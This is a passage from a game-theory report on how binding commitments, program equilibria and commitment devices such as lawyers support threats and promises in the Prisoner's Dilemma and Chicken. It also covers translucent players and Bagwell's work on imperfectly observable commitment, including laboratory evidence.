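Randomising gives Row more power. Row could submit a program that cooperates with probability 0.4 if Column's program is a plain instruction to cooperate, and defects otherwise. Column gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average by submitting that instruction and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Column will therefore cooperate, and Row will get 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 on average. For the same reason, whoever makes the first offer wins in Schelling's imaginary society where everyone can make binding offers. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't weaken such a threat, because the owner has no decision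 left to make after committing to it.

Suppose that both owners submit their programs simultaneously, but Row sees both outputs and may replace the one from Row's program before it takes effect. If Column has submitted a program that always drives on, Row's matching program also returns "drive on". Row now has a decision to make and knows everything that has happened, so a new subgame begins. Row gets 0 by letting the output stand and 1 by changing it to "yield", so subgame perfection requires Row to change it. Column can predict this and get 4 by submitting the program that always drives on. Row's threat is now as empty as the incumbent's, although the code is the same.

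If both owners could change their outputs, they would be in a situation Schelling describes for failed threats. The threat can no longer deter anything, so both sides would gain from undoing the commitment, but they disagree about how. In Chicken, each driver would like the other to yield. Schelling notes that the two sides may be unable to work together even though both want to escape.

### Any outcome above the minmax payoffs

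When the programs do bind their owners, threats in code can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's second theorem covers any game with a finite number of players and actions. If each player is assigned an action, or a probability for each of their actions, and the combination gives every player at least their minmax payoff, then some program equilibrium produces that combination.

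The proof uses a longer version of the matching program. Call the chosen combination the target. With n players, the program contains a table of n² entries. For each player, the table lists that player's part in the target, and also the player's part in holding each of the others to their minmax payoff. All the owners submit the same text, and each copy can tell which player it is acting for. It then does the following:

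1. It compares its own text with the other players' texts, one at a time.
2. If it finds a player whose text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player and stops.
3. If all the texts are the same, it plays its part in the target.

The rest of the proof follows the same path as the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. If every owner submits this program, all the texts match, and the programs play the target.
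2. If one owner submits something else, all the other programs detect the difference and play their parts in punishing that owner.
3. By the definition of the minmax payoff, the owner who switched then gets no more than that payoff, whatever the new program does.
4. The target was worth at least as much, so the owner has not gained by switching.

The proof does not depend on how much players lose by inflicting the punishment. It also has no discount factor, because there are no future payoffs to discount.

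No program equilibrium can give an owner less than the minmax payoff. This is easy to see with two players, because an owner can submit a program that ignores the other program and always plays the safe action, which is defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and yielding in Chicken.

The theorem shows that a single game can produce outcomes that are hard to sustain in a repeated one. Friedman's method provided no threat to support the arrangement in repeated Chicken that gave Row an average of 1.5 and Column 3.75. Two owners can get the same averages by both submitting the same program, which yields when it plays for Row and drives on with probability 3/4 when it plays for Column. If either owner submits a different text, the other's program drives on, and the owner who switched gets at most 1.

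The contrast is sharper in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, where everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average of at least 1/4, but the program game has an equilibrium that gives each owner only 0.1. In it, two players always choose option A, and the third chooses A with probability 0.1. If any owner submits a different text, the other two programs choose different options from each other and everybody gets 0. So nobody gains by switching, even though all three would prefer to match every time.

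Binding threats can therefore support bad outcomes as well as good ones. Tennenholtz's theorem gives a program equilibrium for the outcome worth 0.1 as well as for the one worth 1, but it provides no way for the owners to choose between them.

### Why a milder program does worse

Since the owner can't soften the punishment once the programs are running, it may seem sensible to submit a milder program. After all, the incumbent in the entry game did better by planning to share when there was any chance that newcomers would enter by mistake.

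Submitting a milder program lowers a player's own payoff. Suppose Row and Column are playing Chicken, and Column has submitted the matching program. If Row submits the same program, the texts match, the "otherwise" branch never runs, and Row gets 3. If Row first changes the action after "otherwise" from "drive on" to "yield", the texts differ, so Column's program drives on and Row gets 1.

Two matching programs are a *strict* equilibrium, meaning an owner who switches alone always earns less. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the matching program earns 3 against a copy of itself, and no other text earns more than 1 against it.

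This margin protects the equilibrium against mistakes by the other side. Let ε be the probability that Column submits some other working program by mistake. In Chicken, Row's matching program earns 3 with probability 1 − ε, and at worst 0 the rest of the time. Any other program earns at most 1 with probability 1 − ε, and at best 4 the rest of the time. The matching program is therefore better, whatever form the mistakes take, if

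3(1 − ε) > (1 − ε) + 4ε, or ε < 1/3.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the highest payoff is 5 instead of 4, and the same calculation gives ε < 2/7. These limits allow for the worst possible mistakes. If Column's only mistake is to submit a program that always drives on, Row's milder program earns 1 in every case, and the matching program earns more than that as long as ε is below 2/3. The matching program meets Selten's stricter requirement, which allows for small mistakes.

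Mistakes still do harm. If Column submits the wrong program and that program drives on, Row's program crashes into it, and Row would then prefer to have submitted the milder version. But Row had to choose without knowing about the mistake, and the matching program was the better choice at the time.

A program's owner needs a motive to punish only when writing the program, whereas a player in a repeated game needs one when the punishment is carried out. In repeated Chicken, a driver takes part in the crash because refusing would start the punishment again. In the program game, an owner includes the punishment branch because leaving it out would trigger the other program's punishment.

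This protection depends on comparing whole texts. Suppose Column's program instead yields to any program that yields to it. Row could then delete the punishment branch and still get 3. A small risk that Column's program drives on by mistake would give Row a reason to delete the branch, because Row would then get 1 instead of 0 if the mistake happened. Once Row's program yields to everyone, Column does better to drive on.

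Some equilibria in Tennenholtz's second theorem are not strict, because the theorem only requires the target outcome to give each player at least the minmax payoff. For example, if the target is mutual defection, an owner can add a space to the program's text and still get a payoff of 1.

### Lawyers and other commitment devices

The argument doesn't depend on computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) replaces the program with any *commitment device* that chooses a player's action after observing the other player's device. The device might be an agent, a contract or a newspaper advertisement.

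In the model, every pair of devices must produce exactly one pair of actions. Suppose two shops both advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No two prices fit both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a device respond only to the other device, not to the action that results. If each shop undercuts the other's advertised price by $50, both charge $450.

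Their simplest example is a divorce in which the couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can appear in person or hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. The table below shows the results with the payoffs used earlier, ignoring the lawyers' fees, and each cell lists the first spouse's payoff first.

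| First spouse's choice | Second hires flexible lawyer | Second hires tough lawyer | Second cooperates in person | Second is aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperates in person** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Aggressive in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column, and strictly better against another flexible lawyer. Each spouse can therefore hire one without guessing what the other will do, whereas an owner has to guess which version of the matching program the other owner will submit. The lawyer example avoids this problem by having only one type of flexible lawyer, whom every other lawyer recognises.

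The result is also less robust in Chicken. Suppose flexible lawyers yield only to each other and tough lawyers always drive on. Two flexible lawyers are still an equilibrium, and each spouse gets 3. But if a flexible lawyer meets a tough one, they crash and the payoff is 0, while a spouse who appeared in person and yielded would get 1.

Kalai and colleagues call these commitments voluntary because each player can decline to make one. Each action in the original game has a neutral option, which takes that action without a commitment. The other player's device can detect that no commitment was made, but not which action the player will take, so a flexible lawyer treats a spouse who cooperates in person no better than one who is aggressive. A player can decline only before the game begins, so a spouse who has hired a lawyer cannot dismiss the lawyer halfway through.

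With such devices, two players can reach more outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem provides. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm gets 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter and 0 if it stays out. If each randomises separately, their highest equal payoff is about 2.78 each, which they get by entering with probability 5/9. If they tossed one coin to decide which one enters, each would average 5.

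Kalai and colleagues construct devices that do this without an outside coin. Each firm submits a description of the lottery it wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the rule adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The first firm enters if the result is below one half, and the second enters otherwise. As long as one firm draws its number evenly from the whole range, the result is also evenly distributed, so the other firm can't tilt the lottery through its choice of number. If the descriptions differ, both firms use their fallback actions. Each chooses "enter" as its fallback, so a firm that departs from the plan gets at most 1.

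The fallback is a punishment branch in another form. But the firm that loses the draw would also prefer to enter, because entering gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so the device must bind that firm even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### Where the commitment comes from

All these models can be criticized for assuming what they should explain. The difficult part has always been making a threat impossible to withdraw, and it's no surprise that a threat works once its maker can't withdraw it.

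Serrano offers a partial answer in a discussion of game theory generally. Theorists often distinguish games in which an outsider enforces agreements from games with no such enforcer. Serrano argues that even the second kind relies on outside enforcement in a sense, because when both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, something has to bring about the resulting outcome. By that standard, a program game makes the same assumption as other games, except that the owner's move is a program and its consequences follow from running it.

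The assumption also requires little of the executor, which only has to run the programs and put their outputs into effect. It doesn't have to know what the owners want or decide who has broken an agreement. Each owner makes a separate commitment, so they don't have to sign anything together. Kalai and colleagues point out that whoever sets up their system of commitment devices needs to know which actions are possible, but not the players' payoffs.

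The executor's task is harder than that of the authorities in the prisoners' story. Defecting is in each prisoner's interest at the moment of choice, but in Chicken the executor has to run the punishment branch even when its owner would want to stop it, and sometimes when both owners would.

In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) study a related model in which players submit rules such as "I go on vacation if you go" to a computer or a trusted third party. If the rules deadlock, meaning they don't settle on one outcome, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. With four or more players, every combination of actions can then be an equilibrium, because the players can write rules that deadlock whenever one of them deviates. This includes outcomes that give a player less than their minmax payoff, which no threat in Tennenholtz's two-player games could sustain.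 The additional equilibria depend entirely on an enforcer who imposes the worst payoff on everyone after a deadlock.

The program game therefore explains why an owner would choose a binding threat and why carrying it out then requires nothing more from the owner. It does not establish whether the executor is reliable. Schelling made a similar point about commitments in general. People and states have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, so who can do it and how depends mostly on actual institutions.

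In Schelling's house-buyer example, the seller can offer the third party who holds the bet a small payment to release the buyer. If the third party accepts, the buyer is no longer committed. Schelling suggests that a specialised institution might resist such offers because its business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

An executor that nobody can interrupt would not face this temptation, but a company or an official might. Suppose that the payoffs in Chicken are in money, and that the executor earns a fee of 1 per game for as long as owners trust it. Two owners who learn that their programs are about to crash would get nothing between them, whereas they would get 6 if both yielded. They could therefore offer the executor up to 6 to ignore the programs. If accepting would cost the executor all its future fees, it refuses as long as

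d/(1 − d) ≥ 6, or d ≥ 6/7,

where d is now the executor's discount factor. The owners still need no later round to make their threats work, but this executor does.

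## What a punisher who was free to choose would do

The matching program commits its owner to cooperate with a copy of the program and to punish any other program. The executor enforces both commitments, but the owner might have kept one of them anyway. We can find out which by considering a *free player*, who learns what the other player is about to do and can still choose any action. If a free player would act as the program does in one of these cases, the owner doesn't need to be bound in that case.

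### Threats, promises and warnings

In lecture notes on credible commitments, Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who follows them. By these definitions, the matching program combines a promise to cooperate with a threat to punish.

In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) narrows the word "threat" to a declaration that the speaker will do something they would "manifestly prefer not to do" when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls the declaration a *warning*. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, whereas saying that you will shoot is a threat. A warning only has to convey true information, but a threat also needs a commitment behind it, because the other side knows the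 speaker would rather back down.

A promise needs a commitment whenever its maker would gain by breaking it. Schelling points out that a company needs the legal "right" to be sued so that it can borrow money or sign contracts. When a kidnapper wants to release a hostage, the hostage would gladly promise not to inform the police, but may have no legal way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the hostage could confess to an act that would expose them to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper.

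A player gives something up by keeping a promise that worked or carrying out a threat that failed. When two owners submit matching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both keep their promises and settle for a payoff of 3, and neither program runs its punishment branch.

### In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the promise needs binding

Defecting is the dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so if Row were free to choose, it would defect whatever Column was about to do. The punishment branch also defects against a defector, so "otherwise defect" is only a warning in Schelling's terms.

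However, the matching program cooperates against a copy of itself, which Row would not do if free to choose. Row therefore needs to be bound only to the promise to cooperate.

If Row acts first, Column second, and neither can make commitments, Column defects whatever Row does, so Row defects too and each gets 1. If Column can make a binding promise to cooperate provided that Row does, Row chooses between 3 and 1, and so cooperates. Column doesn't have to commit to defecting against a defector, and Row doesn't have to commit to anything. Schelling likewise concludes that in games of this kind the player who acts second must be able to promise, and that if both act at once, both must be able to.

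Bastianello and Ismail say that Schelling's essay is not entirely clear about whether the players move in turn or at the same time. This matters because Schelling describes a threat as a commitment to a way of responding, which seems to require the other side to move first. In a program game, both owners can commit to a response because each program reads the other's text before it acts.

### In Chicken, the threat needs binding too

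In Chicken, the matching program's threat stops working if Row, its owner, can replace the program's output. Row would then yield to a program that always drives on, and Column would get 4.

The promise needs binding here as well, because a free driver would drive on against one who yields. The table compares the two games.

| Part of the program | What the other player does | Payoff from obeying it | Payoff from doing the opposite | Would a free player obey? |
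|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate with a copy | Cooperates | 3 | 5 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: otherwise defect | Defects | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Chicken: yield to a copy | Yields | 3 | 4 | No |
| Chicken: otherwise drive on | Drives on | 0 | 1 | No |

A free driver would willingly punish a program with a different text that still yields, since driving on against it gives a payoff of 4. Punishing lowers the driver's own payoff only against a program that drives on, but that is the program the driver most needs to deter.

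One of Schelling's examples shows why a player may need the threat and the promise together. The payoffs are below, with the actions renamed and Row's payoffs listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, and Column's as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column acts first. If Row is free to choose, Row will cooperate with a defector, getting 2 instead of 1, and defect against a cooperator, getting 5 instead of 4. Column therefore defects and gets 5.

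Suppose Row makes a binding threat to defect if Column defects, but remains free to choose if Column cooperates. Column then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, because Row would exploit the cooperation, so the threat alone does not make Column cooperate. If Row also promises to cooperate with a cooperator, Column gets 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column cooperates and Row gets 4 instead of 2. Schelling compares this to persuading spies to come forward, which relentless pursuit will not do unless the authorities also promise immunity.

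Threats and promises also differ in who may cancel them. Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can therefore release the person who made it. A threat works only if its target can't cancel it. Suppose the executor let each owner cancel any part of the other's program, leaving the other owner free to choose whenever that part would have applied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column would gain nothing by defecting and cancelling Row's punishment branch, because a free Row would defect anyway. In Chicken, Column could submit a program that always drives on, cancel Row's punishment branch, and get 4, because a free Row would swerve. An ordinary contract, in which each party can release the other, could therefore support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken.

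### How much a threat may cost its maker

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, two early writers on game theory, described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Schelling and Slantchev both dispute that carrying out a threat has to hurt the target more than the person who made it.

Chicken illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a crash would give Row −100 instead of 0, with Column's payoffs unchanged. If Row's program is binding, Column still does best to submit a copy, because Row's loss does not affect Column's payoffs. The larger loss matters only if Row is free to choose, because it gives Row even more reason to yield.

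The harm that punishing does to the punisher also matters if the threat might fail, for example because the other owner submits the wrong program by mistake. For such cases, Schelling suggests threatening only a chance of the punishment. Suppose both owners in Chicken submit a program that yields to a copy of itself and otherwise drives on with probability x. Each then gets 3. An owner who switches to always driving on gets 4(1 − x) on average, which is less than 3 if x is above 1/4. At x = 0.3, that owner gets 2.8, and one who switches to always yielding gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, so either switch leaves the owner worse off.

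If a program that always drives on turns up by mistake, this milder program gets 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for the matching program. A driver who was free to choose would yield every time and get 1, so even the milder threat has to be binding.

The same change would be pointless in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program that sometimes cooperates with a defector weakens the threat and lowers its owner's payoff, because the owner would prefer to punish.

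### Being readable and being bound

A driver who wants to win at Chicken might remove the steering wheel. Collins uses this example in *Strategic moves and commitment* and says that a commitment must be observable and irreversible to be effective. A player is *readable* if the other side can find out, in time to react, what the player will do, and *bound* if the player can no longer change it. A player can be either one without the other. An owner in a program game is both if the program is final, its output takes effect automatically, and the displayed text is the one that runs.

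The table shows what happens when both players are of the same kind.

| Readable? | Bound? | Example | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Owners in a program game | Both can get 3 | Both can get 3 |
| Yes | No | People whose intentions show | Both can get 3 if each expects the other to notice and react to a switch | Both can get 3 only if each expects the other to risk a crash |
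| No | Yes | Owners of secret programs | Both get 1 | An equilibrium of the ordinary game |
| No | No | Ordinary players in a single game | Both get 1 | An equilibrium of the ordinary game |

Secret programs achieve nothing that their owners couldn't achieve by choosing actions themselves, because neither program can respond to the other. Each can only pick an action, perhaps at random, and any punishment written into it, however severe, would have nothing to react to.

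People who can be read but are still free to choose are harder to analyse. Another player can read only their intention, which may change, and that player may also change course in response.

### Players whose intentions may leak

Halpern and Pass (2018) study this case in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. They call players *translucent* if a player who changes plans may reveal the change and so lead the other players to change their plans too.

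In their main example, two large firms each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains a small reward r if it sues and loses a much larger amount p if it is sued. If neither sues, both get 0, and if both sue, each gets r − p. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since suing is better by r whatever the other firm does. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board first, and the decision may leak.

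Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue unless it hears of a coming lawsuit, and believes that this will happen with probability ε. If the firm sues, it gains r for certain and loses p with probability ε, so its average payoff is r − εp. If it doesn't sue, it gets 0. Suing is therefore the worse choice if

εp > r.

If r is 1 and p is 20, any leak probability above 5% keeps the peace. Halpern and Pass joke that two countries might benefit from spying on each other. They add that individuals may leak too, because guilt can show in a person's face or pupil size.

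A firm that hears of a lawsuit can be expected to sue back, because it gets r − p by doing so and only −p by doing nothing. The prospect of a countersuit is therefore a warning in Schelling's sense. It deters a firm from suing only if news of the lawsuit would leak while the other firm can still react. If a firm could wait until the other's decision was final, it could sue without provoking a countersuit.

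One could try to model each leak as a move in a longer game. Halpern and Pass decided against this because a reaction can itself leak and cause another reaction, with no natural end. They instead give each player a belief about where things would settle if that player switched. A player who uses strategy s is rational in their sense if

u(s, b) ≥ u(s′, b′) for every alternative strategy s′,

where u is the player's average payoff, b is what the player believes the other is doing, and b′ is what the player believes the other would do if the player switched to s′. Ordinary game theory assumes that b′ is the same as b, since the other player cannot notice the switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that makes cooperation irrational. But a player who believes that cooperation will meet cooperation and that defection will meet defection compares 3 with 1, and cooperates.

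### Which actions beliefs can justify

Halpern and Pass show that translucent players can't justify every strategy, even with so much freedom in what they believe. A strategy s is *minimax dominated* if some other strategy's worst possible payoff is higher than the best possible payoff from s. No belief can justify playing such a strategy, because the player would do better by switching, whatever the other players did. A player can justify any other strategy by believing that keeping to it will bring its best possible payoff and that switching will bring the worst possible payoff.

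Halpern and Pass assume that both players are rational, and that each believes the other is rational and would still be rational if the believer switched strategies. Each also believes that the other believes all this, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass call this *common counterfactual belief of rationality*.

Their main theorem is that the strategies compatible with this assumption are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. The removal may take several rounds, because a strategy's best and worst payoffs can change once the other player has fewer options.

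In their example, two players each announce a whole number. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, the player with the larger one receives an extra 0.5. Suppose the choices are 1, 2 and 3. A player who announces 1 always receives 1, but would receive at least 1.5 by announcing 2 or 3, so nobody announces 1. Once 1 is ruled out, a player who announces 2 always receives 2, but would receive at least 2.5 by announcing 3. Both players therefore announce 3.

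The question predates the method. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a field in the 1940s, considered a player who "finds out" the other's strategy. Halpern and Pass say this analysis corresponds to one round of removal. In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard behind the early matching program) had players choose rules for responding to strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on without end. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this infinite regress because a program can take another program as its input. Halpern and Pass avoid it by requiring only that players have beliefs about reactions.

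To get something closer to an equilibrium, Halpern and Pass add that each player knows the strategy the other is actually using. A pair of strategies then has to pass two requirements:

1. Both strategies survive the repeated removal.
2. Each player gets at least as much as that player could guarantee by choosing one of the surviving strategies, whatever surviving strategy the other used.

The result is the same if each player also knows exactly how the other would react to a switch. *Translucent Players* (2014) extends the idea to players who randomise. The social dilemmas it covers have an equilibrium in which each player does their part for the best joint outcome with positive probability.

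### The test in the two games

The table lists the best and worst payoffs that each action can bring.

| Game | Action | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | Yield | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | Drive on | 4 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst payoff from defecting is 1, which is below the best payoff from cooperating, so cooperating survives. In Chicken, neither action's worst payoff exceeds the other's best, so both survive. A player can guarantee 1 by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma or by yielding in Chicken. Mutual cooperation and mutual yielding give each player 3, which is more than 1, so both outcomes pass.

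Halpern and Pass contrast their model with program equilibrium, where a player may punish with any action, "although this may be detrimental for him". Translucent players can punish only with a strategy that is rational for them. It is therefore surprising that Chicken passes, because mutual yielding seems to depend on a driver who would rather crash than yield.

The explanation is that the punisher's reaction has to be rational only given what the punisher believes when reacting, and that belief may be false. Suppose Row considers switching from yielding to driving on, and expects Column to react by driving on too. In the construction that Halpern and Pass use for their proof, the punisher believes that the other player is doing whatever suits the punisher best. Column would therefore drive on in the belief that Row was about to yield, expecting a payoff of 4. Row's expectation that Column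 would drive on can thus be correct even though Column's belief about Row would be false.

This requires an unusual leak, in which Column notices enough to change course but not enough to see that Row is now driving on. Such a misunderstanding could happen, and Halpern and Pass deliberately leave beliefs about reactions unrestricted. But it's a weak basis for a threat, because the threat would fail if Column saw what Row was doing.

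A stricter test would require a player who sees the other switch to react with a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation still passes. If Column sees Row switch to defecting, Column does best to defect, and Row gets 1 instead of 3. In Chicken, mutual yielding fails. If Column sees that Row will drive on, Column does best to yield, and Row gets 4 instead of 3.

The stricter test therefore distinguishes the two games in the same way as asking what a free player would do. Translucency can also replace the binding promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if each player would notice the other's switch in time to respond. A player who could switch after the other's action was final would do so to get the payoff of 5.

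### A threat of self-destruction

Some punishments harm the punisher so much that no belief of this kind can justify them. Adding a third action, *wreck*, to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this limits translucent players. A player who wrecks always gets −3, and a player who doesn't gets −1 if the other wrecks. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column wrecks |
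|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −1, −3 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −3 |
| **Row wrecks** | −3, −1 | −3, −1 | −3, −3 |

Wrecking lowers each player's minmax payoff from 1 to −1, so programs can now support a very unequal outcome. Suppose both owners submit the same program. If the two programs' texts match, it cooperates when it plays for Row and defects when it plays for Column, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. If the texts differ, it wrecks. Row would therefore get at most −1 by submitting anything else, and does better by accepting 0. Column has no reason to switch either. Column's program would wreck if Row switched, even though this would greatly reduce Column's own payoff.

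A free Column would not. If Row defected, Column would get 1 by defecting and −3 by wrecking.

Halpern and Pass's test also rules out the threat. Wrecking gives a player at most −3, while defecting gives at least −1, even if the other player wrecks. Wrecking is therefore minimax dominated, and removing it leaves the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Row can guarantee 1 in that game by defecting, so an outcome that gives Row 0 fails the test. Mutual cooperation still passes because it does not depend on wrecking.

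This result depends on the condition "even if the believer switched strategies". Halpern and Pass also prove that if players believe in each other's rationality only under their current strategies, any outcome that gives each player at least what they can guarantee in the full game is possible, including the one that gives Row 0. Row can believe that Column is perfectly rational now but would wreck everything if Row stopped cooperating.

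Swapping the two penalties changes the result. A player who wrecks now always gets −1, and a player who doesn't gets −3 if the other does. The worst payoff from defecting is then −3, which is below the −1 from wrecking, so wrecking and the threat against Row both survive the removal. Column could be willing to wreck for fear that Row would otherwise do it first. In this game, then, the test rules out wrecking only when wrecking hurts a player more than being the victim of it, which brings back something like the "hurt you more" condition that Schelling rejected for binding threats.

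The stricter test rules out the threat under either set of penalties. If Column were free to choose, saw Row defect, and had no reason to expect anything worse, Column would just defect too.

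## Code that is read with errors

So far, this report has assumed that the matching program compares two texts without error. In practice, a transmission fault could make a true copy look different, and a careless comparison could miss a real change, even if nobody intends to deceive. Economists have studied the same problem for commitments in general, and their first result suggested that even a tiny chance of misreading a commitment could remove all its value.

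### Bagwell's example

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) examines the case where one player still moves first but the next player sees the move only almost perfectly.

In Bagwell's example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, economists who studied firms that choose how much to produce, in turn for Stackelberg and at the same time for Cournot. The payoffs below, with the leader's first, come from Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

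| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always does best to match the leader. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by playing C than S, but it gets 2 more if the follower plays S rather than C. If both choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays C, the follower matches, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly before choosing, the leader can play S, the follower matches again, and the leader gets 5, which is 1 more than it gets without commitment.

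Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99% of the time. Bagwell's argument looks at equilibria in which neither player randomises:

1. Suppose the leader is certain to play S. The follower expects this, so if the signal is C, the follower concludes that it is one of the 1% of errors and plays S anyway.
2. The leader can then switch to C without affecting the follower's choice, and get 6 instead of 5. So this is not an equilibrium.
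3. Suppose instead that the leader is certain to play C. The follower plays C whatever the signal, and the leader would get only 3 by switching to S. This is an equilibrium, and each player gets 4.

The leader loses its advantage even if the signal is right 99.9999% of the time, because the argument holds whenever either signal can follow either choice.

The same reasoning can make a threat ineffective. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, applied it to the chain store that faces a newcomer in each of a series of towns. In their model, the chain has a small chance of being able to bind itself in advance to a plan covering every town, and newcomers see that plan with a slight error. If random plans are ruled out, the only equilibrium outcome is that newcomers enter every town and the chain never fights. Newcomers infer a committed chain's plan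 from the equilibrium, not from the signal they see. A chain that had planned to fight could therefore drop the plan without attracting any more entry.

### Equilibria that keep the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomisation. If players can randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment whenever the noise is small.

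With a signal that is 99% accurate, the leader in this equilibrium plays S with probability 0.99 and C with probability 0.01. If the signal is C, either the leader played S and the signal was wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or the leader played C and the signal was right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99. These are equally likely, and the follower gains 1 by matching the leader's move in either case, so S and C are equally good replies. If the signal is S, the leader almost certainly played S, so the follower plays S.

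The leader must also be indifferent, or there would be no reason to randomise. Let a be the probability that the follower plays S after a signal of C. The leader's average payoffs are

- 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01a) from playing S, and
- 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99a) from playing C.

The two payoffs are equal if a = 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49, and the leader then gets about 4.99, almost the full 5. The commitment works only because the leader does not play S in one game out of a hundred. If the leader always played S, the follower would have no reason to pay attention to the signal.

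Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate, and that there is a third equilibrium in which the leader rarely plays S. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in typical games with several leaders and followers, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noise-free game is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

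Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one close to full commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter found this choice unusual, because it rejects a strict equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse, for one that depends on players being indifferent between options. Models of learning mostly don't favour commitment either. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several ways populations might adjust their behaviour over time, and only one always led to commitment.

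### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the prediction on students in Berlin, using money payoffs with the same structure as Bagwell's. In the perfect-signal sessions, the follower received the sheet on which the leader had written a choice. In the noisy sessions, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope, and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal on the outside was right. The follower then chose before opening the envelope. Players kept their roles but never met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many leaders chose S.

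| Accuracy of the signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction looks reasonable for beginners with a 90% signal, but fails as they gain experience. Followers who saw a noisy signal of S replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases, although in the equilibrium without randomisation they always reply with C. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four signal qualities and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

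The experiment is weaker evidence for the randomised equilibrium. Signals of C became rare as leaders learned to play S, which left few chances to check whether followers answered them in the predicted proportions. Huck and Müller give a simpler explanation, that most followers replied to the signal as if it were the leader's choice and leaders learned to rely on that. They suspect that commitment dropped under perfect observation because those students got bored.

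### Errors of limited size

In Bagwell's game, the follower can always dismiss a signal as an error, but this is harder if errors are limited in size. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) studies two firms that can choose any quantity up to some maximum. The follower sees the leader's quantity with an error that stays within a narrow band. If the signal is far above the Cournot quantity, the leader must have produced more than that quantity.

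Greinecker and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which extends the idea behind subgame perfection to players who see only part of what has happened. It requires a sensible reply to every possible signal, including those that the expected choice could not have produced. They prove that if the band is narrow enough, the leader's average profit in every such equilibrium is at most slightly lower than under perfect observation.

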